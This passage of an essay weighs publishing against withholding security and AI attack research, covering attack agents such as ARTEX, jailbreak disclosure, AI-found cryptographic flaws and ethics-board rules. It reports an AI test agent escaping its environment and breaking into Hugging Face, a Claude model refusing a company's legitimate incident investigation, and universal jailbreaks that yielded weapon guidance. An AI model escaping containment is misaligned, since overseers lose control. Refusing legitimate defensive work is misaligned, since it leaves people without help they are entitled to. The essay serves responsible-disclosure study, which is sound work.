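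The benefit in premise 2 and the harm played down in premise 1 therefore tend to grow together. A team can't fully claim both that its dataset is realistic enough to train detectors and that it is too ordinary to interest a criminal. The email team comes closer than most to being able to claim both, because criminals already send huge numbers of their own phishing emails.

### Premise 3: other people can check the claims

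*Intent Laundering* is good evidence for premise 3. AdvBench came out in 2023, and more than 5,700 papers cite it, HarmBench or the main datasets derived from them. Golchin and Wetter could count the duplicates and test the wording because anyone can download the lists. Endgame's researchers had similarly written that it is all too easy to train an AI model slightly too closely on its test material and show only its best results, and that open releases reduce the problem.

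Trusted reviewers could do this checking in private. Elastic's post itself suggests letting authors who fear their model is dangerous submit it for review. If the reviewers confirmed both the science and the danger, the authors would withhold the model and publish a report with advice on protection.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested AI agents on software flaws that the public did not know about. They published anonymised scores and the scripts that produce their tables, but withheld the attack instructions, repairs and activity logs, and invited other researchers to request controlled access. Readers can check the arithmetic without access, but need it to check whether the grading programs scored repairs fairly.

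Private review can catch a bad measurement, and a conference could arrange it. But a few chosen people look at the material once, with the questions that occur to them at the time. Nobody in 2023 would have thought to appoint the two employees of a data-labelling company who re-examined AdvBench for duplicates three years later. Publishing material doesn't guarantee that somebody checks it promptly, since thousands of papers had cited the lists and their offshoots by then, and any of those researchers could also have looked for duplicates. It does allow anyone to check the data for as long as people use it.

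Heldt and colleagues raise a different problem that would exist even without criminals. Once a test and its solutions are public, future AI models may learn them in training or find them online, and their scores will then partly measure recall. Publishing a test of AI agents therefore helps outsiders check current results but makes later results harder to trust. Premise 3 is stronger for the email team's response records than for a set of hacking problems, because no model's score depends on keeping those records secret.

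### Premise 4: publicity makes vendors fix flaws

Supporters of full disclosure thought that companies would not fix flaws until embarrassment or customers forced them to. Good evidence from ordinary software supports this view. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Publishing working attack code might add to the pressure, though the study measured only the effect of disclosure.

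Premise 4 is weaker where nobody can release a patch. Endgame's researchers, who generally favoured publishing, made an exception for AI systems that generate convincing text, images and sound. Their reason was close to Shevlane and Dafoe's point that human weaknesses have no quick patch. Phishing exploits such weaknesses, so if the email team released its program to pressure vendors, it could hope for better mail filters at best.

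Attack agents cause a different difficulty, because thousands of organisations each have to find and fix their own weaknesses. Many of the weaknesses ARTEX exploits are easy to fix in principle. The FBI lists weak administrator passwords, forgotten partner portals and old services that get less attention than a company's main products. But publicity has little effect on an organisation that doesn't know it has the problem, and there is no single company to embarrass into fixing them all.

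A supporter of publication could answer that defenders benefit from seeing a tool even when they can't remove the weakness it exploits. The FBI, for example, was able to tell organisations to look for the word "artex" in file names and in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, also told Sabin that agents may be easier to detect than human intruders because they try so many things so quickly. But the FBI warns that attackers may change the labels. It also says that the speed of an ARTEX attack leaves defenders little time to respond to the alarms it sets off, and a thief may need only to copy the data and leave.

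### Whether defenders can turn information into repairs

Premises 2 and 4 depend on defenders being able to use what they learn about an attack. Heldt and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with AI agents as attackers and defenders. The agents tried either to exploit a flaw or to repair it without breaking the software, and a grading program scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Four of the five software environments contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some they had privately reported and nobody had yet patched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had built.

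Seven agent systems produced enough results to compare. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The largest gap was in an environment where attacks averaged 0.603 and repairs 0.083. The researchers warn that these gaps don't show whether attack or repair is stronger, because the two have different criteria for success. They also chose software they knew well, so the five environments don't represent software in general.

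A second part of the study used 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public, and three systems each tried to attack and repair every flaw. An attack succeeded if it triggered the flaw, and a repair succeeded if the patched program still built and no longer showed signs of the exploit.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
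| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Repair's lead in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. In two further sets of tests, on cryptographic software, repair scored higher, so the study doesn't support a general claim that AI favours attackers.

The repairs often didn't hold up under further attack. In 117 rounds, one agent changed the code and a second agent, which could see the patch, then attacked it. The attacker won 115 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair failed to build or broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. The rounds also continued from one another, so they amount to far fewer than 117 separate trials. Another set of 524 tests, in which the original exploit no longer worked, may be a better guide. At least one other exploit worked in 92 of them, or about 18%, though some of those tests were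 of unfinished repairs.

These "subsequent attacks" took place between AI agents in a laboratory. Heldt and colleagues didn't study how criminals used a published flaw, so their results can't show who gains from disclosure. Their most relevant experiment gave some agents a hint about where in the code the flaw was. For one system, GPT-6 Sol, the hint improved one of nine repairs and made no difference to the rest. Of seven attacks, one scored better with the hint, two scored worse and four scored the same. This is far too little data to settle the question, but there is no sign that the hint mainly helped the attacker.

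Human defenders are also limited by time. Happe and colleagues describe the case of cURL, a data-transfer tool in billions of devices, whose maintainers used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. People began sending in reports written by AI. In 2025 the share of reports that described a real problem fell from its usual 15% to 5%, while the number of reports reached a record, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying. AI-written reports have since become much better, which is welcome, but the maintainers now spend hours a day reading good ones, and each report still has to wait until someone can deal with it.

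### What remains of the case for withholding

Suppose that all four premises are partly true, as the evidence suggests. There are still three reasons to hold some material back.

Publishing an attack tool can't be undone. Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on October 8, 2026, after reports of abuse. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. By then people had made copies and altered versions. ARTEX control panels are often visible from the internet, so installations can be counted. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 panels between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer removed the code. Researchers and authorised testers run some of them, and news of the attacks probably attracted users of both kinds.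 But removing the code clearly didn't stop the tool from spreading.

CyberStrikeAI's open-source version was also withdrawn after attackers had used it. The Chinese security company ThreatBook took it down two months after acquiring the tool in late September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), programmers had made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, and some independent copies remain online. The project's front page had told people to use the tool only on systems they owned or had permission to test.

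A team can't take back an attack tool or dataset after publishing it, but a team that waits can still publish later. This is a good reason to delay when the worst outcome is serious and the team is unsure how likely it is. It is a poor reason to withhold everything, since harmless data can't be recalled either. Delay also harms defenders if they lack material that attackers already have.

The benefits of release also depend on whether defenders act on it. An attacker can download a tool and use it the same day, while a defender has to work out what it means for their own systems and find the time and money to change them. Hultquist told Sabin that incident response firms around the world were at capacity and that some were turning cases away. The attackers who used Cairn got into ten organisations largely through weaknesses that security people have understood for years. Those organisations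 hadn't acted on the warnings they already had, and another release might not have changed that.

Agents also become more capable after release, because users can replace the AI model inside them. Two of the three systems that Heldt and colleagues tested on the 209 flaws ran different models in the same software, OpenCode. With GPT-5.5 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, successful attacks rose from 161 to 201, but successful repairs only from 175 to 178. This is one pair of models on one kind of flaw, and another pair might differ. But if the pattern were common, an agent that seemed balanced between attack and defence at release could later favour attackers without any change to its code.

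Attackers already choose among models. ARTEX works with models from many companies, and the FBI found that attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese ones that didn't refuse requests described as penetration testing. The attackers in the Cairn case switched to a stronger version of DeepSeek's model when the weaker one failed against a target. Happe and colleagues point out that a new model may also get around safeguards that worked when the tool's authors tested them. They doubt it is fair to blame authors for improvements that nobody could have foreseen. That argument is getting harder to make now that researchers have seen how much a new model can improve a tool.

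Happe and colleagues have experience building attack tools, as Happe and Cito created the attack agent cochise. The group thinks that agents could eventually help organisations that can't afford penetration testing, but expects attackers to gain more in the short term. They advise putting defence first and keeping the attacking parts of a project behind access controls.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders responding to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to investigate with one of Anthropic's Claude models, but the model's safeguards made it refuse, so the company had to use an openly downloadable model instead. Supporters of open release can fairly argue that those who control access to a tool won't always anticipate who needs it. But Hugging Face was a known company with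 an obvious reason to ask, and a system that had approved it in advance could have met its need without giving everyone else the same help.

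## Options between full publication and secrecy

A team with attack material can publish it later, publish part of it, or give it only to certain people. These options hold back different attackers for different lengths of time, and teams often combine them.

### Waiting, and releasing in stages

In a delayed release, a team publishes everything, but only on a set date or once defenders are ready. This protects people who would otherwise be attacked before a fix reaches them. USENIX lets authors request an embargo, which keeps an accepted paper off its website until the symposium opens, so a paper finished in January 2027 could stay private for about seven months. Defenders have to wait too, and the delay achieves nothing if nobody uses the time to build a defence or if someone else publishes the same thing first.

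Staged release means publishing weaker versions first and watching for misuse before releasing stronger ones. The best-known example is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI released a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with a few research groups. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

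That finding is hard to interpret, because the danger may have been exaggerated or the early versions may have been too weak to interest anyone. Staged release also became much less effective in August, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access, so it could cut off customers who misused the model.

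Staged release works best for things that come in weaker and stronger versions, as AI models do. It would work less well for the email team's phishing emails, because a fraudster needs only one good email and might find it in the first hundred released.

### Leaving out the dangerous part

Redaction means removing whatever would help an attacker most and publishing the rest. *Broken Quantum* (2026), a study of flaws in software that simulates quantum computers, describes the kinds of flaw but withholds the details of how to exploit them until the software's makers have had time to respond. Readers of a redacted paper can't check everything, and redaction fails if they can work out the missing part from what was published.

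A team can go further and publish its results without the tool that produced them. Google did this in March 2026 with research on elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits, its basic units, could break this cryptography in minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, but still far more than any existing machine has.

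Google withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations the computer would run, and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. This cryptographic method lets other people confirm that Google had working circuits of a certain size without seeing the circuits themselves.

The circuits stayed secret for 63 days. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, then published his own in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but about 11% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. In a later open competition, more than a hundred participants and their AI agents cut a combined measure of qubits and operations to less than half of Google's, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026).

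Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's software to forge a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's, when no such circuit existed. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but readers had been relying on the quality of Google's code as well as on the mathematics.

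Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, concluded that "we should just publish openly." *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports his reasons. The team had already published the main technique in an October 2025 paper. Announcing a secret solution also drew attention to the problem and showed other researchers that it could be solved, which is sometimes the hardest thing to find out.

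Schrottenloher is a specialist, so his success doesn't show how long a redaction would stop ordinary criminals. No one could have used the circuits for a theft either, because the hardware to run them doesn't exist. The episode is better evidence about skilled rivals, who can use a published performance figure as a target. AI agents like those in the competition will probably speed up such reconstruction and let less skilled people do it.

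### Gated access

Under gated access, a team shares attack material only with people it has vetted or who have signed terms. This keeps the material from casual misusers and leaves a record of who has it.

*RiskHarvester* (Basak, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2025) restricts access to its dataset, RiskBench. Programmers often leave passwords in code they post publicly, and few have time to remove them all, so the paper presents a tool that ranks database passwords by danger. The tool multiplies a score for the value of the data behind each password by a score for how easily an outsider could reach the database. To test it, the researchers built RiskBench from 1,791 pairs of passwords and databases in 188 public code repositories, recording by hand what kind of sensitive data each database held and where it was.

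The tool is public, but an attacker could use RiskBench as a list of targets, so the group shares it only with researchers and tool developers, under a data protection agreement.

This gate probably protects less than it appears to. RiskBench extends an older public dataset that lists the passwords and their location in the code. An attacker could also run the public tool on the same repositories, if they are still online. In the group's tests, the tool found 90% of the names that reveal what a database contains and 94% of the valid database addresses. RiskBench would save the attacker some checking, but they could rebuild most of the list without it. Before gating one item, a team should check whether someone could rebuild it from the items the team publishes.

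Restricting access can also fail in more ordinary ways. A thief can get the data by posing as a researcher, or an approved researcher can lose a laptop that holds it. Strict admission rules may exclude small companies and researchers without well-known employers, who might need the data most. Somebody also has to answer requests for years after the authors have moved on to other work.

### Coordinated disclosure

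In coordinated disclosure, researchers warn a system's maker privately and agree on a deadline, after which they publish. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and keeping the flaw private until then protects users. *Broken Quantum* set a 90-day embargo and listed a reporting channel at each of 13 organisations, from IBM to CERN.

Telling a system's designers about an attack before publishing it can work well, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. One of the company's AI models found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

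HAWK's designers had weeks to check the mathematics before the public announcement, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after it, according to the industry newsletter qtonicquantum. Withdrawal solved the problem because one team was responsible for HAWK and nobody was using it yet.

Jailbreaks are rarely resolved so cleanly. The same technique may work on several companies' models, so telling one company leaves the others' users exposed, while telling all of them means more people know the technique. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public.

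It is also unclear when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually implement a fix, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. The two sides may mean different things by "fix", since blocking one technique can leave the underlying weakness in place. An embargo could sensibly end when the company has blocked the reported technique, since waiting for a model that nobody can jailbreak might delay publication indefinitely.

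Reporting routes differ as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described them in August 2026:

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Reward programme | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, for the same weapons | Reward programme | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
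| Anthropic, for cyberattacks using its Fable 5 model | Open programme, without payment | No confidentiality agreement; researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on timing |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No stated process |
| Meta | Excluded from any disclosure programme | None |

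In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic have people who read reports sent to their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, but the programmes' agreements forbid researchers to discuss even a repaired jailbreak without permission. The law is unclear on whether a researcher may warn a second company.

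### Proposals for repairing jailbreak disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to accept reports all year round and to publish their standards for judging severity. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could warn governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. The companies would also share data on jailbreaks with one another, through an agreement several of them already have.

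Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would grade it and notify every affected company at the same time, under an embargo. It would later pay the researcher a reward funded by the companies, help the researcher publish, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixed its models. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

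Companies have reason to resist because an acknowledged report creates a record that a victim's lawyers could later use to show negligence. Published repair times could add to this worry. FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to take part. A clearinghouse holding working jailbreaks for every major model would also attract thieves, and it would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

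Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the outcome, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks. Their modest proposals still seem easy to justify. Letting a researcher warn a second company about a shared weakness does the first company little harm, and Anthropic already allows it for cyberattacks.

### A conference that requires sharing

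Security conferences, by contrast, push researchers to share their material publicly. The preliminary call for the 2027 USENIX symposium requires every submission to include an appendix that lists the paper's artifacts, such as code and datasets, and explains how to obtain them or why the authors can't provide them. To have a paper accepted, authors must publish any submitted artifact that they can make public. The organisers recognise some reasons for not sharing publicly, including licences, "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects. Authors who withhold material for such reasons should still let reviewers see it in confidence if possible.

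Under USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts, authors could withhold material only if reviewers accepted their reason. Otherwise, they had to share it or have the paper rejected. Ethical concerns could justify withholding items such as interview transcripts or attacks on unfixed flaws. Authors who withheld a sensitive item still had to publish everything else, and would lose their place at the symposium if they restricted access to harmless material.

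The 2026 organisers recommended gated access for sensitive artifacts. Authors could deposit these in an archive such as Zenodo, which stores research data permanently and can require readers to request permission, and put everything else in a second, public deposit. Code-sharing sites such as GitHub didn't qualify because the organisers wanted permanent storage. Permanent storage helps people check a result ten years later, but it also makes a mistaken release harder to undo.

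The accepted reasons for withholding have become broader. USENIX's main call for 2026 gave the example of preventing misuse of attack methods "before defenses are deployed", which suggests a delay. The 2027 wording, "adversarial risk", has no time limit. A team could cite it for a tool that will always be dangerous, but so could a team that simply dislikes sharing. The rule therefore relies heavily on reviewers being willing to question the stated reason.

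### The cryptography discoveries of late 2026

Within a week in late 2026, the same company published one set of attacks on cryptography and confirmed that it was withholding another.

On November 30 Anthropic published an attack that one of its models had found. The attack targets certain problems in lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had sent the results two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it also told the US government before publishing.

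CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which the panel published the same day, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the current US standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already far from practical. The new result matters because it shows that one way of scaling up the standards would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack, and recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards and use the highest security level they can.

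Full publication is easy to defend in this case because no criminal could run the attack, and cryptographers needed its details to judge whether a better version might threaten the standards. The panel's assessment also gave non-specialists more useful information than a frightening headline would have.

The second set of discoveries became public on December 2, when US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems. They described no "immediate and widespread threat" in their joint statement, but the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" the same day, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed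 up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

The warning was about a discovery separate from Anthropic's lattice paper, though many people had assumed it was about that paper. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre corrected this the next day, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms, and he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

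In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods.

There is a good argument for withholding the methods. With most software flaws, the maker needs the details to write a patch, but here the replacement already exists. Organisations can install it without knowing what is wrong with the old system, so publishing the details now would mainly help attackers.

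Secrecy has caused problems, though. Organisations can't tell which of their systems to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved methods, without saying whether anyone has broken them. Outsiders also can't check the claims the way they can check those in the lattice paper. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies and the White House coordinated their statements on December 5, partly to calm these fears. Coordinating them on December 2 would have prevented some of the confusion without revealing any more about the methods.

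The secret may get out before the repair is finished. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could, and officials have now confirmed that the weaknesses exist. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to replacements by mid-2027. The US government's deadlines for its most important systems are 2030 and 2031, and Britain's is the end of 2030. Google's circuits stayed secret for only two months, but Google had published exact performance figures and much of the technique. The two companies have given rivals far less to work with, so their secret may hold longer. Even so, it makes sense to treat the secrecy as a delay and use the time to replace the old systems.

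### What the email team should release

The email team should replace the names of real companies in its phishing emails, remove any working links, and publish the emails openly in a permanent archive as soon as the paper appears. Fraudsters can already write their own phishing emails, so restricting or delaying access would inconvenience the makers of email filters with almost no gain in safety.

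The team should keep access to the program restricted. They could describe in the paper how it works, let the conference's reviewers examine the code in confidence, and offer the program to filter makers and other researchers who sign an agreement. Filter makers should get it a few months before the paper comes out, so they have time to train their filters on its output.

Requiring approval to get the program offers only a modest benefit, because a competent programmer could build something similar from the paper, perhaps in an afternoon with an AI coding tool. The team therefore shouldn't make honest applicants wait months. It should also reconsider the requirement after a year, because if similar programs are common by then, the requirement may be keeping out more defenders than criminals.

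Whether to publish the response records is harder to decide. On their own they reveal little, but the emails will be public, and anyone who combined the two could sort the emails by how many people each one fooled. The team should therefore publish average results for broad types of email, remove identifying details from the individual records, and restrict access to them. Other researchers could still request the records to check the analysis. This assumes the volunteers' consent form allows sharing. The university should make a permanent staff member responsible for the requests, since the student who collected the data will probably have left by the time most of them arrive.

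## Which research on people and animals an ethics board reviews

When the email team applies to its ethics board, the board must first decide whether it has authority over the study. In the United States, that depends mostly on the Common Rule. The current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

The rule covers only research with a federal connection, but universities often require approval for other research too. In *IRBs and Security Research*, Garfinkel (2008) reported that MIT, Harvard and Berkeley required approval for all research on people, whoever paid for it. A private company that uses its own money to test its chatbot on volunteers usually doesn't need approval, even if it runs the same experiment as a university.

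### How a board sorts applications

The board starts by asking whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that sends its staff fake phishing emails to find out who needs training isn't doing research, because it only wants to know about its own staff. If it designs the exercise to learn how people in general respond, it probably is. Garfinkel found no exception for pilot studies in the rule. Journalism, criminal investigations and authorised national security operations don't count as research.

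Next, the board asks whether the research involves human subjects. Any communication counts as interaction, so someone who receives a single email becomes a subject if the researcher uses what it reveals about them. Changing someone's surroundings for the research, called an intervention in the rule, can also make them a subject. Even without contact, a person is a subject if the researcher obtains or uses identifiable private information about them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or gave it for a specific purpose and expected it not to be made public. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is.

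Research that obtains data by interacting with people is human-subjects research even when the data is neither private nor identifiable, according to Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions*. Researchers sometimes wrongly assume that anonymous data puts such work outside the rule.

The information must be about the person, though. A researcher who phones a company to ask which mail filter it uses interacts with an employee but learns about the filter, not the employee. Garfinkel suggests asking whether the experiment would still be useful if a random process had produced the data. If it would, the researcher should use random data instead of data from people.

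Some research on people is exempt from most of the rule. Three exemptions matter most to security researchers:

| Exempt research | Main conditions | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys, interviews, educational tests and observation of public behaviour | Researchers record no identities, or disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably harm people legally, financially or professionally, or the board checks the privacy protections | Asking office workers how they choose passwords |
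| Harmless behavioural interventions | Adults agree beforehand; the activity is brief, painless and unlikely to offend or to have lasting effects; the conditions on identity and disclosure in the row above also apply | Volunteers sorting real emails from fake ones |
| New uses of existing private information | The information is publicly available, or researchers record it without identities, contact nobody and don't try to identify anyone | Studying a public archive of company emails |

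The exemption for harmless interventions would suit the email team if it told volunteers what the study was about. If it pretended to be testing a new email layout, the exemption would apply only if the volunteers had agreed beforehand to take part, knowing that the researchers would hide or misrepresent the study's nature or purpose. The exemption therefore can't cover misleading people who don't know there is a study.

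Researchers usually can't declare their own work exempt. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* bars researchers from making this decision alone, and Garfinkel reports that few organisations allow it.

Studies that don't qualify for an exemption may still get expedited review, in which the board's chair or another experienced member reviews the study alone. That reviewer can approve the study or require changes but can't reject it. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Its type of research must also be on a list that HHS published in 1998. The list includes research on individual behaviour, so many security studies can qualify.

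Comparing a study's risks with those of daily life is awkward for research on fraud. People receive phishing emails every week, so a researcher can argue that one more is an everyday risk. But if people also received threatening calls from criminals in a relative's cloned voice every day, an experiment imitating those calls would count as minimal risk by the same argument, which few boards would want to accept.

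Everything else goes to the full board. It has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. A majority of those present must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the arrangements for choosing subjects, getting consent and protecting privacy are adequate. The board can invite a computer security expert to advise it, but the expert can't vote. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but can't approve one it has rejected.

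### Passwords, posts, crowd workers and staff

Criminals who break into a website often post its password list online, and researchers use such lists to study how people choose passwords. The researchers contact nobody, so the board has to decide whether the list contains identifiable private information. The passwords are private, since users typed them in for a specific purpose and expected them to stay secret. If the list also includes email addresses, many of the users are identifiable, which makes them human subjects.

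The study can still be exempt if the researchers record the passwords without the addresses and don't try to identify anyone. They could also argue that it is exempt because the list is publicly available. The exemption's wording doesn't distinguish between information that people published themselves and stolen information that someone else published, but a cautious board may not want to rely on that. A list of passwords with no names or addresses may involve no human subjects at all, although some people put their own name in their password.

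Researchers who run the website are more likely to need approval. Garfinkel imagines a forum operator who gradually makes the password rules stricter and counts how many new passwords fail, without logging users' network addresses. Garfinkel thought this needed approval because people had generated the data and it wasn't public. Under the current wording, a stronger reason is that changing the password rules for research is an intervention.

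Collecting jailbreaks from a public web forum usually involves no human subjects, because people who post publicly can't expect their posts to stay private. It becomes human-subjects research if the researcher joins the conversation to see how people respond. Closed groups are harder to classify. Garfinkel gives the example of 10,000 photographs from a social network. A researcher could compare the camera serial numbers hidden in the files to work out which users shared a camera and might live together. Garfinkel thought the human-subjects rule probably didn't apply if the photographs were public, but was unsure about photographs open to a large community but not to everyone.

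An AI security team might pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to write prompts that break a chatbot's safeguards. If the team only wants the prompts, it is studying the chatbot, and the workers are more like contractors than subjects. If it also studies which workers succeed and why, the workers become human subjects. The study could then qualify for the exemption for harmless interventions if the workers are adults who agree to write ordinary trick prompts. It probably couldn't if they have to write about child abuse or suicide, because researchers would have reason to expect distress or offence.

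Test emails sent to unsuspecting staff get the closest attention of the four. The email is an interaction, so employees are human subjects even if the researchers record only how many people clicked. Neither exemption for contact with people applies, because the email isn't a survey and the employees haven't agreed beforehand. The board may use expedited review if the risk is minimal, but it has to consider what happens to an employee whose manager finds out they clicked, and decide whether the researchers may go ahead without consent.

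In all four cases, the board's decision depends on how the researchers deal with people and what they record about them, and hardly at all on how dangerous the resulting material is. If the email team dropped its volunteers and only built the phishing program, the board would have no human subjects to protect and nothing to review, even though the program is the part of the team's work a fraudster would most want. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that boards may also decline to review how researchers disclose software flaws because it involves no human subjects, or may lack the expertise to review it.

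### Harm to people outside the study

Ethics boards do review studies with human subjects, but under the Common Rule they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Such effects include a criminal learning from a published dataset how to write better phishing emails.

A board that wanted to consider misuse could dispute this. Someone can use a dataset the day they download it, so the effect isn't long-range, and a working program is arguably a tool rather than knowledge. But the rest of the provision concerns "risks to subjects", and the future victims of a phishing program aren't subjects of the study that produced it.

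Boards weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge a study should produce. The email team can therefore claim better spam filters as a benefit, while the board does not count better fraud as a risk. The board may also have stopped reviewing the study before the team decides what to publish, because even studies that need regular review usually stop needing it once only data analysis remains.

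A reasonable argument for the limit is that a small committee at one university is poorly placed to predict how society will use a discovery, and the power to try would let it block research whose conclusions it disliked. Garfinkel describes critics who already saw boards as censors. One group pointed out that the Watergate reporting badly harmed President Nixon, and doubted that a board would have allowed it if journalists had needed approval. But the rule's example is a study's effects on public policy, which are harder to predict than criminals' use of a phishing program.

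In March 2022 SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, recommended that boards identify risks to living people other than the subjects and try to reduce them. Its report, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), points out that from 1975 the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had not been subjects of the Tuskegee study but had probably caught syphilis from men who were. The regulations don't forbid boards from considering non-subjects, and the committee found that many boards already did.

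The committee wanted to keep this duty narrow, partly because researchers complain about "mission creep", meaning boards taking on more and more tasks. It advised boards to review risks to non-subjects only when those risks are more than minimal, and to concentrate on harm that the research causes directly, a criterion it called "causal proximity". If a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative, that harm is direct, but any bad reaction the relative then has to an unusual treatment is indirect.

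Suppose one of the email team's volunteers forwards a payroll notice to a colleague, who panics and closes a bank account. The colleague's loss comes fairly directly from the study, so a board following the recommendation could ask the team to prevent it. The same would apply if the published records embarrassed an identifiable workplace, because the committee counted harm from the release of results. If a criminal uses the emails to defraud a stranger two years later, that loss is a much less direct result of the study, because the criminal has to find the emails, decide to use them and succeed.

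The fraud doesn't fall within the board's scope just because it is more likely, since SACHRP treats a harm's probability separately from how directly the research causes it. A board could therefore be nearly certain that criminals would use a new attack agent, as they used ARTEX, and still conclude that it shouldn't consider the victims. SACHRP's recommendation is only advice, however, and doesn't change the Common Rule.

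Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme, state in a security self-assessment whether criminals, terrorists or others could misuse the results. If so, they have to explain how the project will limit the danger, and the proposal may go to a security review. Suggested measures in the guidance for the previous programme, Horizon 2020, included changing the research design and publishing only some of the results.

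The email team would have to discuss its program on that form, which is more than the Common Rule requires. But applicants judge their own projects, want the grant, and have to answer before they know what they will find. The requirement also applies only to EU-funded projects, so it doesn't cover European teams with other funding.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

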